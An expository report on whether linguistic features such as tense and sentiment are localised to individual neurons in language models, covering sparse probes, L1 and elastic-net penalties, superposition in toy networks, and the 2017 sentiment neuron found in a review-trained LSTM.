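# Localising tense, sentiment and other linguistic features to individual neurons with sparsity constraints

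## What it means to tie a linguistic feature to a neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody programs grammar into it, but a model that reliably continues "yesterday she" with "walked" and not "walks" must carry some information about tense in the numbers it computes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, want to know where that information is. The simplest answer would be a single neuron, one number that is high on past-tense verbs and near zero everywhere else. A few neurons like this are known. The best known, in a 2017 network trained on product reviews, tracked whether a review was favourable. It is much less clear how often single neurons track features this way in large models. Many of the methods for finding out impose sparsity, a limit on how many units may take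 part, and their results are easy to misread because "neuron", "feature" and "localised" each have more than one meaning.

### From text to neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a given text.

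Inside the MLP, a matrix W₁ stretches the residual vector h into a much longer list, a nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of that list separately, and a second matrix W₂ shrinks the result back to its old length (b₁ and b₂ are learned constants):

a = σ(W₁h + b₁)  output = W₂a + b₂

Each entry of a is one neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example of a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses the same definition and counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero. In the open Pythia family, the 70-million-parameter model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has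 about 524,000.

Many papers also call one coordinate of the residual stream a neuron, but this report calls it a dimension. σ treats each neuron separately, while nothing in the model's design treats the coordinates of the residual stream separately. As a result, the choice of axes matters for neurons. For example, if two neurons receive the sums 1 and −1, ReLU returns (1, 0). Rotating the vector (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Interpretability researchers call a coordinate system whose axes matter in this way a privileged basis. There is some reason to expect a past-tense feature to line up with one axis of a privileged basis. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because every part of the model reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix that could absorb any rotation.

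Trained models depart slightly from this rule. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated the whole stream of a trained model, adjusted its matrices to match, and saw almost no change in its loss (its prediction error), as the theory requires. Yet in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. They suspected Adam, the usual rule for updating weights in training, because it scales the step for each weight separately. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since small models trained with plain gradient descent did not show the effect. These results mean only that the axes are not perfectly arbitrary, which does not make a residual dimension a good candidate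 for a tense detector.

The choice of coordinates can greatly affect how many units are needed to explain a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". They needed about a hundredth as many units when they picked MLP neurons as when they picked coordinates of the MLP's output, one matrix multiplication later. Earlier work had used these output coordinates as its "neuron" baseline, so part of the case against neurons relied on measurements of the wrong units.

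### One feature, several neurons

Here, a feature is a property of the text that a person can name, such as past tense. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in much the same way, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the property a concept and uses "feature" for the structure inside the model that represents it.

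Features often appear as directions in activation space. Subtracting the average activation vector over negative adjectives from the average over positive ones gives a direction along which sentiment varies. A new vector's position along that direction is a weighted sum of all its coordinates. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed such a direction in the residual stream of the small GPT-2 model, then found four more by other methods. None of the five was sparse, and they pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between 0.73 and 0.99.

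A linear probe is also a weighted sum with a threshold, but it learns its weights from labelled examples. It should return present for the activations at "walks" and past for those at "walked". Sparsity links probes to neurons because a probe with only one nonzero weight uses a single neuron. Much of the later evidence depends on how much accuracy a probe loses as more of its weights become zero.

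Four more terms describe how features and neurons can fail to match. They are easiest to keep apart with invented cases.

- A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature only: it fires on past-tense verbs and on nothing else.
- A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones: it fires on past-tense verbs and also on the names of chemical elements.
- A distributed representation spreads one feature over several neurons: thirty neurons together separate "walked" from "walks", though none does it well alone.
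- Superposition packs more features into a layer than it has dimensions: 1,000 neurons hold past tense, positive sentiment and 3,000 other features, so the directions overlap and a reading of one picks up traces of others.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though people often treat them as proof. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a small counterexample. A system with three dimensions could code "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). A change of coordinates turns these into (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and the system behaves exactly as before as long as no nonlinearity intervenes. Every dimension now responds to all three features, yet there are still only three features in three dimensions. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, one can show that a single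 neuron is polysemantic or that a single feature is distributed. To show superposition, one has to count more features than neurons, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis in large language models.

The vocabulary has not fully settled either. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, but Gurnee and colleagues describe a case that does not fit. In their example, 100 neurons represent 200 features, and each neuron serves one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, so every feature is on a single neuron. A sentiment feature in such a layer could be represented by one neuron alone, and that neuron would still be polysemantic. Real layers are probably mixed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that cleanly interpretable neurons and polysemantic ones often occur in the same layer, so little can be inferred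 about a neuron's neighbours from finding that it is interpretable.

### Why tense and sentiment

Tense suits this kind of work because it has few labels and they are easy to obtain. Universal Dependencies, a cross-language standard for annotating grammar, has five values for its *Tense* feature: past, present, future, imperfect and pluperfect. English uses only past and present. Each label belongs to a single word, so a researcher can pair it with the activations at that word's token. One English collection annotated to the standard has 25,084 tokens labelled past or present.

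The labels, however, follow word forms rather than time. In "I had been there", both "had" and "been" are labelled past, and nothing marks the pluperfect they form together. In "he was watching TV", "watching" is labelled present. "Yesterday" refers to the past but has no tense. A neuron that fires on "walked", "gone" and "yesterday" may therefore track past time quite accurately and still score badly as a detector of past tense. Past tense is also not universal. Dahl and Velupillai, in *The Past Tense*, count 134 languages that mark it in a sample of 222.

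Sentiment, by contrast, is a matter of degree and belongs to phrases and whole passages. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, split into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. Most short phrases were rated neutral, and strong sentiment built up in longer ones. Negation can also reverse the sentiment of the words it applies to. For example, a sentence in the set saying that a film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or intelligent humour is negative, although most of its content words are positive.

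It is not obvious which tokens to examine when looking for sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found that models gather sentiment information at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas and names, which a search limited to emotional words would miss. When they removed the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying Treebank sentences, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone.

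A single direction may also not capture all of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares activations in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for good and bad versions of the same events, written in different tones and for different audiences. A shared sentiment direction was very reliable on average, but for an individual pair of texts it accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. A single neuron that tracked the shared direction perfectly would therefore detect praise and blame well, but would miss most of the difference in activations between them.

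### Three places to put the constraint

Researchers can impose sparsity on the probe, on a code learned from the activations, or on the model itself, and what a positive result can mean depends on which they choose.

A sparsity constraint on the probe limits its weights. Gurnee and colleagues train k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 has to pick a single neuron. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so the method can only find localised features that already exist. But if past tense is spread evenly over 500 neurons, a 1-sparse probe still picks one of them, and only its poor accuracy shows that the feature isn't localised.

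A sparse autoencoder applies the sparsity constraint to a learned code. This auxiliary network rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of units, called latents, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Solinsky and Pakhomov used 32 latents for every dimension of the model. With that much room the autoencoder could copy its input, so training forces nearly all latents to zero on any given token, either by keeping only the k largest or by penalising the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty). A latent that is active on plural nouns is therefore a unit of the autoencoder that the constraint helped to create, not a unit of the model, and its direction may run across hundreds of neurons. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can produce interpretable latents even where there is no superposition, so an interpretable latent does not show that the model's own neurons mixed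 several features.

Researchers can also apply the constraint while training the model, keeping most weights or most activations at zero. A past-tense neuron in such a model is part of the model's own computation, but the constraint may have caused it to form, and an ordinary model trained on the same text may have no similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues doubted this approach, expecting attempts to remove superposition either to hide it or to produce uncompetitive models.

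### Four meanings of "localised"

A paper that reports that a neuron "encodes" tense may be making any of four claims, each stricter than the last if it is taken to include the earlier ones.

1. The neuron predicts the feature. Its value separates past-tense verbs from present-tense ones.
2. It responds to nothing else. Outside past-tense verbs it stays near zero.
3. Changing it changes the output. Push its value down, and the model shifts from "walked" towards "walks".
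4. No other neuron does the same job. Without this one, the model has lost the distinction.

Two measures help test the first claim: recall, the share of past-tense verbs on which the neuron fires, and precision, the share of its firings that fall on past-tense verbs. Both depend on the examples the researcher chose. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.95 out of 1. But by raw count, titles made up less than half of what it fired on. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

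The second claim is therefore very hard to establish. A thorough check would require searching billions of tokens for rare triggers and defining the feature precisely. One of their neurons fired on French text and also on French names in English text. Whether that is one feature or two depends on the definition. Similarly, a neuron that fires on "gone" in "has gone" counts as a pure past-tense neuron under one labelling scheme but not another.

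Prediction does not imply the third claim either. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more latents that mark plural nouns than latents that alter the verb when changed. Some of the information a probe can read therefore makes no difference to agreement. Conversely, a polysemantic neuron can shift the tense of a verb while also disturbing something unrelated. Barez and colleagues require the first three claims together in their textbook case. A "blue" neuron should activate strongly on the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and be able to move the output towards or away from blue things.

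Studies are most likely to leave the fourth claim untested. Adding a neuron that duplicates one already selected does not improve a sparse probe, so the probe can miss a whole set of duplicates. Finding them requires removing the selected neuron and probing again. Ablation, which sets a neuron to zero or to its average, can hint at whether duplicates exist. Gurnee and colleagues found that zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model plausibly has other neurons with much the same function, though the smaller increase could also mean that the neuron never mattered much.

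A group of neurons can together meet a standard that no single neuron in it meets. To apply both parts of the standard, Arora and colleagues test whether subject–verb agreement survives when they replace every neuron outside the group with its average activation, and whether it collapses when they replace only the neurons in the group. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B come close to passing both tests on simple English sentences. Subject–verb agreement is therefore sparse in that model, but this result doesn't tie it to any single neuron.

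## Why a sparsity constraint points to single neurons

A penalty on a probe's weights pushes the probe toward reading a feature from one neuron rather than several, even if other neurons hold the same information. A penalty on activations pushes the network itself toward storing the feature in one neuron, which changes what the network learns. Both penalties can be a sum of absolute values, but they support different conclusions about where a feature like tense is.

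### How a penalty sets weights to zero

Suppose a probe has to tell past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. For verb i, let aᵢ be the list of neuron activations, and let yᵢ be 1 for past and 0 for present. The probe has a weight wⱼ for each neuron j and a constant c. Its output is the probability that the verb is past:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·aᵢ + c)))

where w·aᵢ is the weighted sum of the activations. Training looks for the weights that minimise

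−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the logistic loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The other two are the L1 and L2 penalties, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths. Statisticians call L1-penalised regression the lasso, L2-penalised regression ridge regression, and the mixture the elastic net. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained probes with this loss on BERT and three other models. They included L1 to pick out a few focused dimensions and L2 to pick out groups of dimensions that encode a feature together.

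The difference between the penalties is clearest near zero. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ₁ to the L1 penalty but only 0.0001λ₂ to the L2 penalty. L2 barely penalises small weights, so almost every neuron that helps a little gets one. The L1 penalty grows at a constant rate from zero, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless raising it lowers the logistic loss faster than the penalty grows.

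There is a simple formula for this in linear regression when the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated. If b is the weight without any penalty, Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give the penalised weights as

L1: sign(b) · max(|b| − λ₁/2, 0)
L2: b / (1 + λ₂)
elastic net: sign(b) · max(|b| − λ₁/2, 0) / (1 + λ₂)

With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, unpenalised weights of 3 and 0.8 become 2 and 0 under L1, 1.5 and 0.4 under L2, and 1 and 0 under the elastic net. L1 subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's magnitude and stops at zero, while L2 divides each weight by a constant, so nonzero weights stay nonzero. The elastic net shrinks the weights in both ways, so Zou and Hastie multiply its result by 1 + λ₂, which keeps the zero weights at zero.

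Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, explains the same thing with a picture that also covers correlated inputs. When the two weights of a regression are plotted on a plane, the pairs whose absolute values sum to at most t form a square with its corners on the axes. The pairs whose squares sum to at most t form a disc. Pairs with equal prediction error form ellipses around the unpenalised solution. As an ellipse grows, it often first touches the square at a corner, where one weight is zero. The disc has no corners, so an ellipse would first touch it at a point where a weight is zero only by coincidence.

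A k-sparse probe limits the number of nonzero weights without penalising their size. This constrains sparsity more directly than an L1 penalty does, but finding the best subset of neurons is hard because there are more than 10²¹ ways to choose 8 from 2,048. The L1 penalty is a practical substitute because its loss is convex, so any local minimum is also global.

### Tense spread over two neurons

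Now take a model in which two neurons carry past tense. On past-tense verbs one has activation 0.8 and the other 0.6, and on present-tense verbs both are at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, drop the logistic function and require the weighted sum to be 1 on past-tense verbs:

0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and all of them classify the verbs perfectly. Only the penalty distinguishes them.

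| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| (0, 1.67) | 1.67 | 2.78 |

L2 is lowest when the weights are proportional to the activations, at (0.8, 0.6), while L1 is lowest at (1.25, 0). Producing one unit of output requires a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 on the first neuron alone or 1/0.6 = 1.67 on the second alone, so shifting any of the output to the second neuron raises the total weight. The L1 probe therefore selects one neuron even though the feature is distributed over two. It would still select only the first neuron if the activations were 0.61 and 0.60.

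Real data is noisier than this example. If each neuron has independent noise of equal variance, the variance of the probe's output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. From the last column, this variance is 56% higher when the probe reads only the first neuron than when it reads both. The logistic loss then favours using both neurons, and the L1 penalty must be strong enough to outweigh this. The elastic net has the same trade-off because its L2 term also penalises the sum of the squared weights. In this example, it drops the second neuron only when λ₁ is at least 7.5 times λ₂, and at λ₁ = λ₂ its weights are (0.86, 0.52). The number of neurons a penalised probe selects therefore depends on both the model and the penalty.

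The choice of penalty therefore matters. Durrani and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ using a score with two equally weighted parts. The first subtracts any accuracy lost to the penalties. The second increases with the gap in accuracy between the top-ranked 20% of dimensions and the bottom 20%, so penalties that concentrate the information at the top of the ranking score higher. The score also guards against setting λ₁ too high, since they found that a very high λ₁ could select a few focused dimensions and still predict badly.

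If the two neurons have identical activations, the L1 penalty does not determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose both have activation 0.7 on past-tense verbs. The weights (1.43, 0), (0, 1.43) and (0.71, 0.71) all give the correct output, and all have an L1 penalty of about 1.43. Zou and Hastie prove that, for identical inputs, any split of the total weight is equally good under L1, while L2 and the elastic net give both inputs the same weight. Real neurons are never quite identical, so noise in the sample determines which one L1 favours. A second sample of verbs may favour the other, and two research groups could then report different "past-tense neurons" in the same model.

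The elastic net reduces this problem gradually. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute target values, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂. This bound is 0.2/λ₂ at ρ = 0.98 and zero when the inputs are identical. Zou and Hastie had gene data in mind, where researchers want the whole group of related genes rather than an arbitrary member. Someone asking whether a tense neuron is the only one of its kind also needs to find the whole group.

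They also point out that when inputs outnumber examples, the lasso can select at most as many inputs as there are examples. With 200 labelled verbs and a layer of 2,048 neurons, it would select at most 200 neurons even if 500 encoded tense.

### Fewer labelled examples

Despite these problems, there is a good statistical reason to use L1 when most neurons are irrelevant. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) asked how many labelled examples logistic regression needs when only r of its n inputs matter. With an L1 penalty, it is enough for the number of examples to grow as log n times a polynomial in r and a few other quantities. With an L2 penalty, the number needed in the worst case grows at least linearly with n, even if a threshold on a single input determines every label.

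The difference is large for language models. A layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons and a layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384. A requirement proportional to n grows eightfold from the smaller layer to the larger, while one proportional to log n grows by 27%. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, L1's error stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs, while L2's error rapidly approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

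The proof for L2 depends on rotation. Rotating all the activation vectors and the weights in the same way changes neither the weighted sums nor the sum of the squared weights. The L2 probe therefore makes the same predictions whether it receives neurons or rotated mixtures of neurons. Ng shows that every method with this property has the same weakness, because it cannot use the fact that the relevant direction lies along an axis. L1 can use this fact, since rotation changes the sum of the weights' absolute values.

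High accuracy from an L2 probe is therefore no evidence that the neurons matter as units. A sparse probe can provide such evidence, provided its accuracy falls when researchers randomly rotate the activations before fitting it. But Ng's guarantee for L1 assumes that a few inputs are enough. If tense is spread thinly over 500 neurons, then r, the number of relevant inputs, is 500, and L1's advantage over L2 can disappear.

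### A penalty on the activations

So far only the probe has changed, not the model. The penalty can also be applied to the activations, which together form the model's code for the text. Suppose the code for "past tense" is (1, 0), so that one neuron is active and the other is silent. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, stays at 1, but the L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41. A code of length 1 spread evenly over n neurons has an L1 norm of √n, or 10 for a hundred neurons. Penalising the L1 norm of the activations during training therefore pushes features towards the axes.

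This idea comes from research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, represented small image patches as weighted sums of learned patterns φᵢ. For each image I, they looked for coefficients aᵢ that minimised

Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels, and σ is a scaling constant. The second term penalises activity. They tried the absolute value, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. Among codes of equal variance, all three favour those with the fewest nonzero coefficients.

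They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Nearly all the patterns turned into short edges at particular positions, orientations and scales, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells in the visual cortex. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that mostly extend over the whole patch and don't resemble those stimuli. In tests on artificial images built from known components, the sparse method recovered the components even when they overlapped.

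A network could lower the activity penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving all its coefficients and doubling the patterns to match. This problem matters for every later method of this kind. Olshausen and Field prevented it by adjusting the length of each pattern so that every coefficient kept the same variance.

Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focuses on codes with more units than the input has effective dimensions. Many such codes can reproduce the same input, and the sparsity penalty determines which one the network uses. Sparse autoencoders for language models also combine extra units with a sparsity penalty, but they encode the model's activations instead of image patches.

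The penalty also amounts to an assumption about the data. As *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* explains, minimising the cost above is the same as finding the most probable code if reconstruction errors are Gaussian and each coefficient is drawn independently from a distribution that peaks at zero. When S is the absolute value, this is the double-exponential distribution, which Tibshirani also identified as the assumption behind the lasso. The assumption is reasonable for edges in a photograph, since most are absent from any given patch. It suits tense less well, because past tense is common among verbs and far from independent of other properties of the sentence.

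### Why rare features share neurons

"Sparse" can describe a feature that is rarely present in the text or a code in which few units are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* finds that sparser features share neurons more, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. A sparsity penalty on the code discourages this sharing and so favours single neurons.

The toy networks receive n artificial features and must pass them through m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Each feature xᵢ is absent most of the time, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

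h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The columns of W are the directions that represent the features.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. One option is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The other is W = [1, −1], which stores both features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only x₁ is present, at 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the output is correct, (0.7, 0), because ReLU changes the −0.7 for x₂ to zero. If both are present, at 0.7 and 0.5, then h = 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is 0.5 too low for each feature.

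Whether sharing or dropping gives less error depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose the features are independent, equally important, and each present with probability p. The expected error from sharing is p²/3, because it arises only when both are present. The expected error from dropping the second feature is p/3 − p²/4, even with the best constant guess in its place. Sharing therefore gives less error when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.003 from sharing and 0.031 from dropping, while at p = 0.9 it is 0.27 from sharing and 0.10 from dropping.

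Without the ReLU, the network would be linear, and any overlap between two features' directions would add to the loss, whatever its sign. The best solution would then store the m most important features and ignore the rest. With the ReLU, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is present, and a negative bias can remove small positive overlaps too. The trained networks switch abruptly from one arrangement to another. With five features in two dimensions, the network stores only the two most important when features are common. It stores four, in two opposite pairs, when each feature is absent 80% of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, at 90%.

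### Five tenses in two dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues work out this kind of packing exactly for features that exclude one another. For example, each word has at most one of the five tense values in Universal Dependencies. We can place past, present, future, imperfect and pluperfect in that order around a circle of radius α, 72 degrees apart, and encode each word as the point for its tense. To read the code, we take its dot product with each of the five directions, add a bias b, and apply ReLU.

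The correct tense should give 1, and its neighbours should give 0. The product of a direction with itself is α², and its product with a neighbour is α² cos 72°, so

α² + b = 1  α² cos 72° + b = 0

Since cos 72° is 0.309, the squared radius α² is 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447, and b is −0.447.

| Angle from the word's tense | Product | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
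| 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

Two numbers are therefore enough to recover any of the five tenses without error. A word with no tense has the code (0, 0), which correctly gives five zeros. But neither dimension represents a single tense. The first coordinate is 1.20 for past, 0.37 for present and pluperfect, and −0.97 for future and imperfect. Rotating the circle would change all these values without changing the readings.

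The construction fails when two of the features occur together. If some form counted as both past and future, the two codes would add up, and the readings for past and future would both be −0.171 before ReLU and 0 after it. The reading for present, which lies between them, would be 0.447. The network would therefore miss both correct tenses and give a weak reading for a wrong one. Values of a single grammatical category don't occur together, but a verb can be both past and plural, so tense and number could not share a circle in this way.

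The same method fits any number of features into two dimensions, but the weights grow as features are added. For a hundred features, α² is about 507 and b is about −506. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat large input weights combined with negative biases as suggestive evidence of superposition in real models. In their construction, the two shared dimensions correspond to the residual stream, and the five ReLU units that read from them are monosemantic neurons, one for each tense. A feature can therefore be in superposition in the residual stream and still have its own neuron one step later.

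### What a nonlinearity does to the axes

Like the residual stream, the hidden code h in these networks has no preferred axes. It would have them if a ReLU acted on h itself, as it does on the neurons of an MLP. Activations then cannot be negative, and two lists of non-negative numbers are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but any non-zero vector perpendicular to (0.71, 0.71) has a negative entry. So for a layer of m neurons to hold m perpendicular features, each feature needs its own neuron.

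Ng lists ordinary neural networks among the rotationally invariant methods, as long as their random starting weights favour no direction. This invariance applies only to a network's inputs, which the network multiplies by a matrix before applying any nonlinearity, as an MLP does with the residual stream.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests this with ten features and five neurons, training a thousand networks at each level of rarity and keeping the best. When each feature is present at least half the time, every neuron represents one feature. When features are present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important each have their own neuron, and three more share the other two. At 12% only one neuron is monosemantic, and at 8% none are. Below about 4%, each of the ten features corresponds to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

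A nonlinearity therefore encourages alignment but does not force it. These networks use their hidden ReLU only when the task requires it. If the hidden layer has a bias, training raises all the activations into the positive range, where ReLU has no effect. The paper therefore turns to a task that requires the nonlinearity, computing absolute values, and finds the same gradual change from monosemantic to polysemantic neurons. This task also shows that a neuron can be monosemantic without representing a whole feature. Without superposition, each feature needs two monosemantic neurons, one for its positive values and one for its negative values.

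Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, λ‖h‖₁, removes superposition from the toy networks. A feature that activates two neurons equally has the code (0.71, 0.71) and an L1 norm of 1.41, whereas a feature with its own neuron has a norm of 1, so a strong enough penalty eliminates the arrangement in pairs. The penalty alone would not separate features stored in opposite directions along one axis, since (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have the same norm, but ReLU rules out the negative value. With one neuron per feature, five neurons can represent only five features, so the network has to drop the least important ones, and its error goes up.

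*Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that this loss will be severe in language models, where many features, such as a mention of a minor public figure, probably occur less than once in a million tokens. That prediction assumes a fixed number of neurons. If a model computed only its active neurons, replacing one polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones would add little computation. Experiments on models trained to be sparse can test whether this works in practice.

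### Which features should get their own neuron

By this theory, a feature is more likely to have its own neuron if it is common and if representing it greatly improves the model's predictions. Past tense and plural number are good candidates in English, because most sentences have a tensed verb and the model often has to predict whether "walk", "walks" or "walked" comes next. Sentiment should be more likely to have its own neuron in a model trained on reviews than in one trained on general text. The name of a particular village is rare, so it should share neurons with other features.

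Dedication is also a matter of degree. The paper defines a feature's dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with no overlap scores 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, and a member of a regular pentagon 2/5. Small differences in frequency can change these shares suddenly. When one feature in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it altogether and put the other four into opposite pairs.

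The toy networks also tend to represent features that appear together in perpendicular directions and features that exclude each other in opposite directions. Past and present tense exclude each other on any one verb, so under this theory they would lie at two ends of one direction in the residual stream, where negative values are possible. If two features always appear together and dimensions are scarce, the network may represent only their sum. A neuron that seems to represent past tense could then represent past tense combined with something that usually accompanies it, such as narrative prose.

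These predictions come from small networks trained on artificial features, and according to the paper, it is very uncertain how much carries over to real models. But one of its observations matches earlier work on language models. When features are moderately rare, many toy neurons have a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of their strongest activations come from the main feature, while the others produce weaker ones. A researcher who checked only the strongest activations could therefore conclude that a neuron responds only to the past tense when it also responds to other features.

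## The sentiment unit found in 2017 and its re-examination

If common and useful features are the most likely to get their own neuron, sentiment in a model of product reviews should be close to the ideal case. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a sentiment neuron in such a model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They came across it while testing whether a network that only learns to predict the next byte of a text (roughly, the next character) would learn enough about meaning to help with judging sentiment.

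They used a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running state, which is its only record of what came before. This one had a single layer of 4,096 units. In a standard LSTM, unit j holds a cell value cⱼ and updates it at every step t:

cⱼ(t) = fⱼ(t) · cⱼ(t−1) + iⱼ(t) · gⱼ(t)

The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content g enters. Each gate depends on all the units but acts on only one. The multiplicative variant keeps this scheme and learned faster in the team's trials. The team trained it on one pass through 82 million Amazon reviews, which took about a month on four GPUs.

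### How a penalised probe led to one unit

To test the network on sentiment, Radford and colleagues ran labelled texts through it, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, and trained a logistic regression on them. They chose an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when labels were scarce. On the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, this classifier reached 91.8%, against 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that system, which had used 6,920.

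Ng had shown that L1 regularisation reduces the number of labelled examples needed when most inputs are irrelevant. Because L1 helped here, the team suspected that only a few of the 4,096 units mattered. The probe did use what OpenAI called "surprisingly few of the learned units", and one weight stood out.

Radford and colleagues then tested that unit alone on IMDB film reviews. A histogram of its final values had two peaks, one mostly of negative reviews and the other mostly of positive ones. A single threshold classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%, and the team concluded that almost all the sentiment information the model retained was in this one unit.

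The histogram and the 92.30% accuracy are strong evidence that the unit predicts sentiment, but the conclusion about the other units doesn't follow. The gain of 0.58 points shows that they add little to what this unit provides, but they would also add little if they carried the same information.

The unit seems to track the tone of the recent text, which usually matches the reviewer's verdict but can differ from it. Radford and colleagues call it an estimate of local sentiment. Its value changes as the network reads, with large jumps at words like "best" and "horrendous". In OpenAI's example, a phrase about something that "got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence. *Sentiment Neuron* (Chada, 2017) studied the released network on Yelp reviews and found the same large updates at full stops. It also reports failures in which the unit scored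 sarcasm as praise, or turned positive when an unhappy customer ended by recommending a different restaurant.

### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

Because the network predicts the next byte, it can also generate reviews. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. It produced lines like "Best hammock ever!" at +1 and complaints about blank packages and broken products at −1. This experiment involves no probe, so it shows that the network itself uses the unit to generate text.

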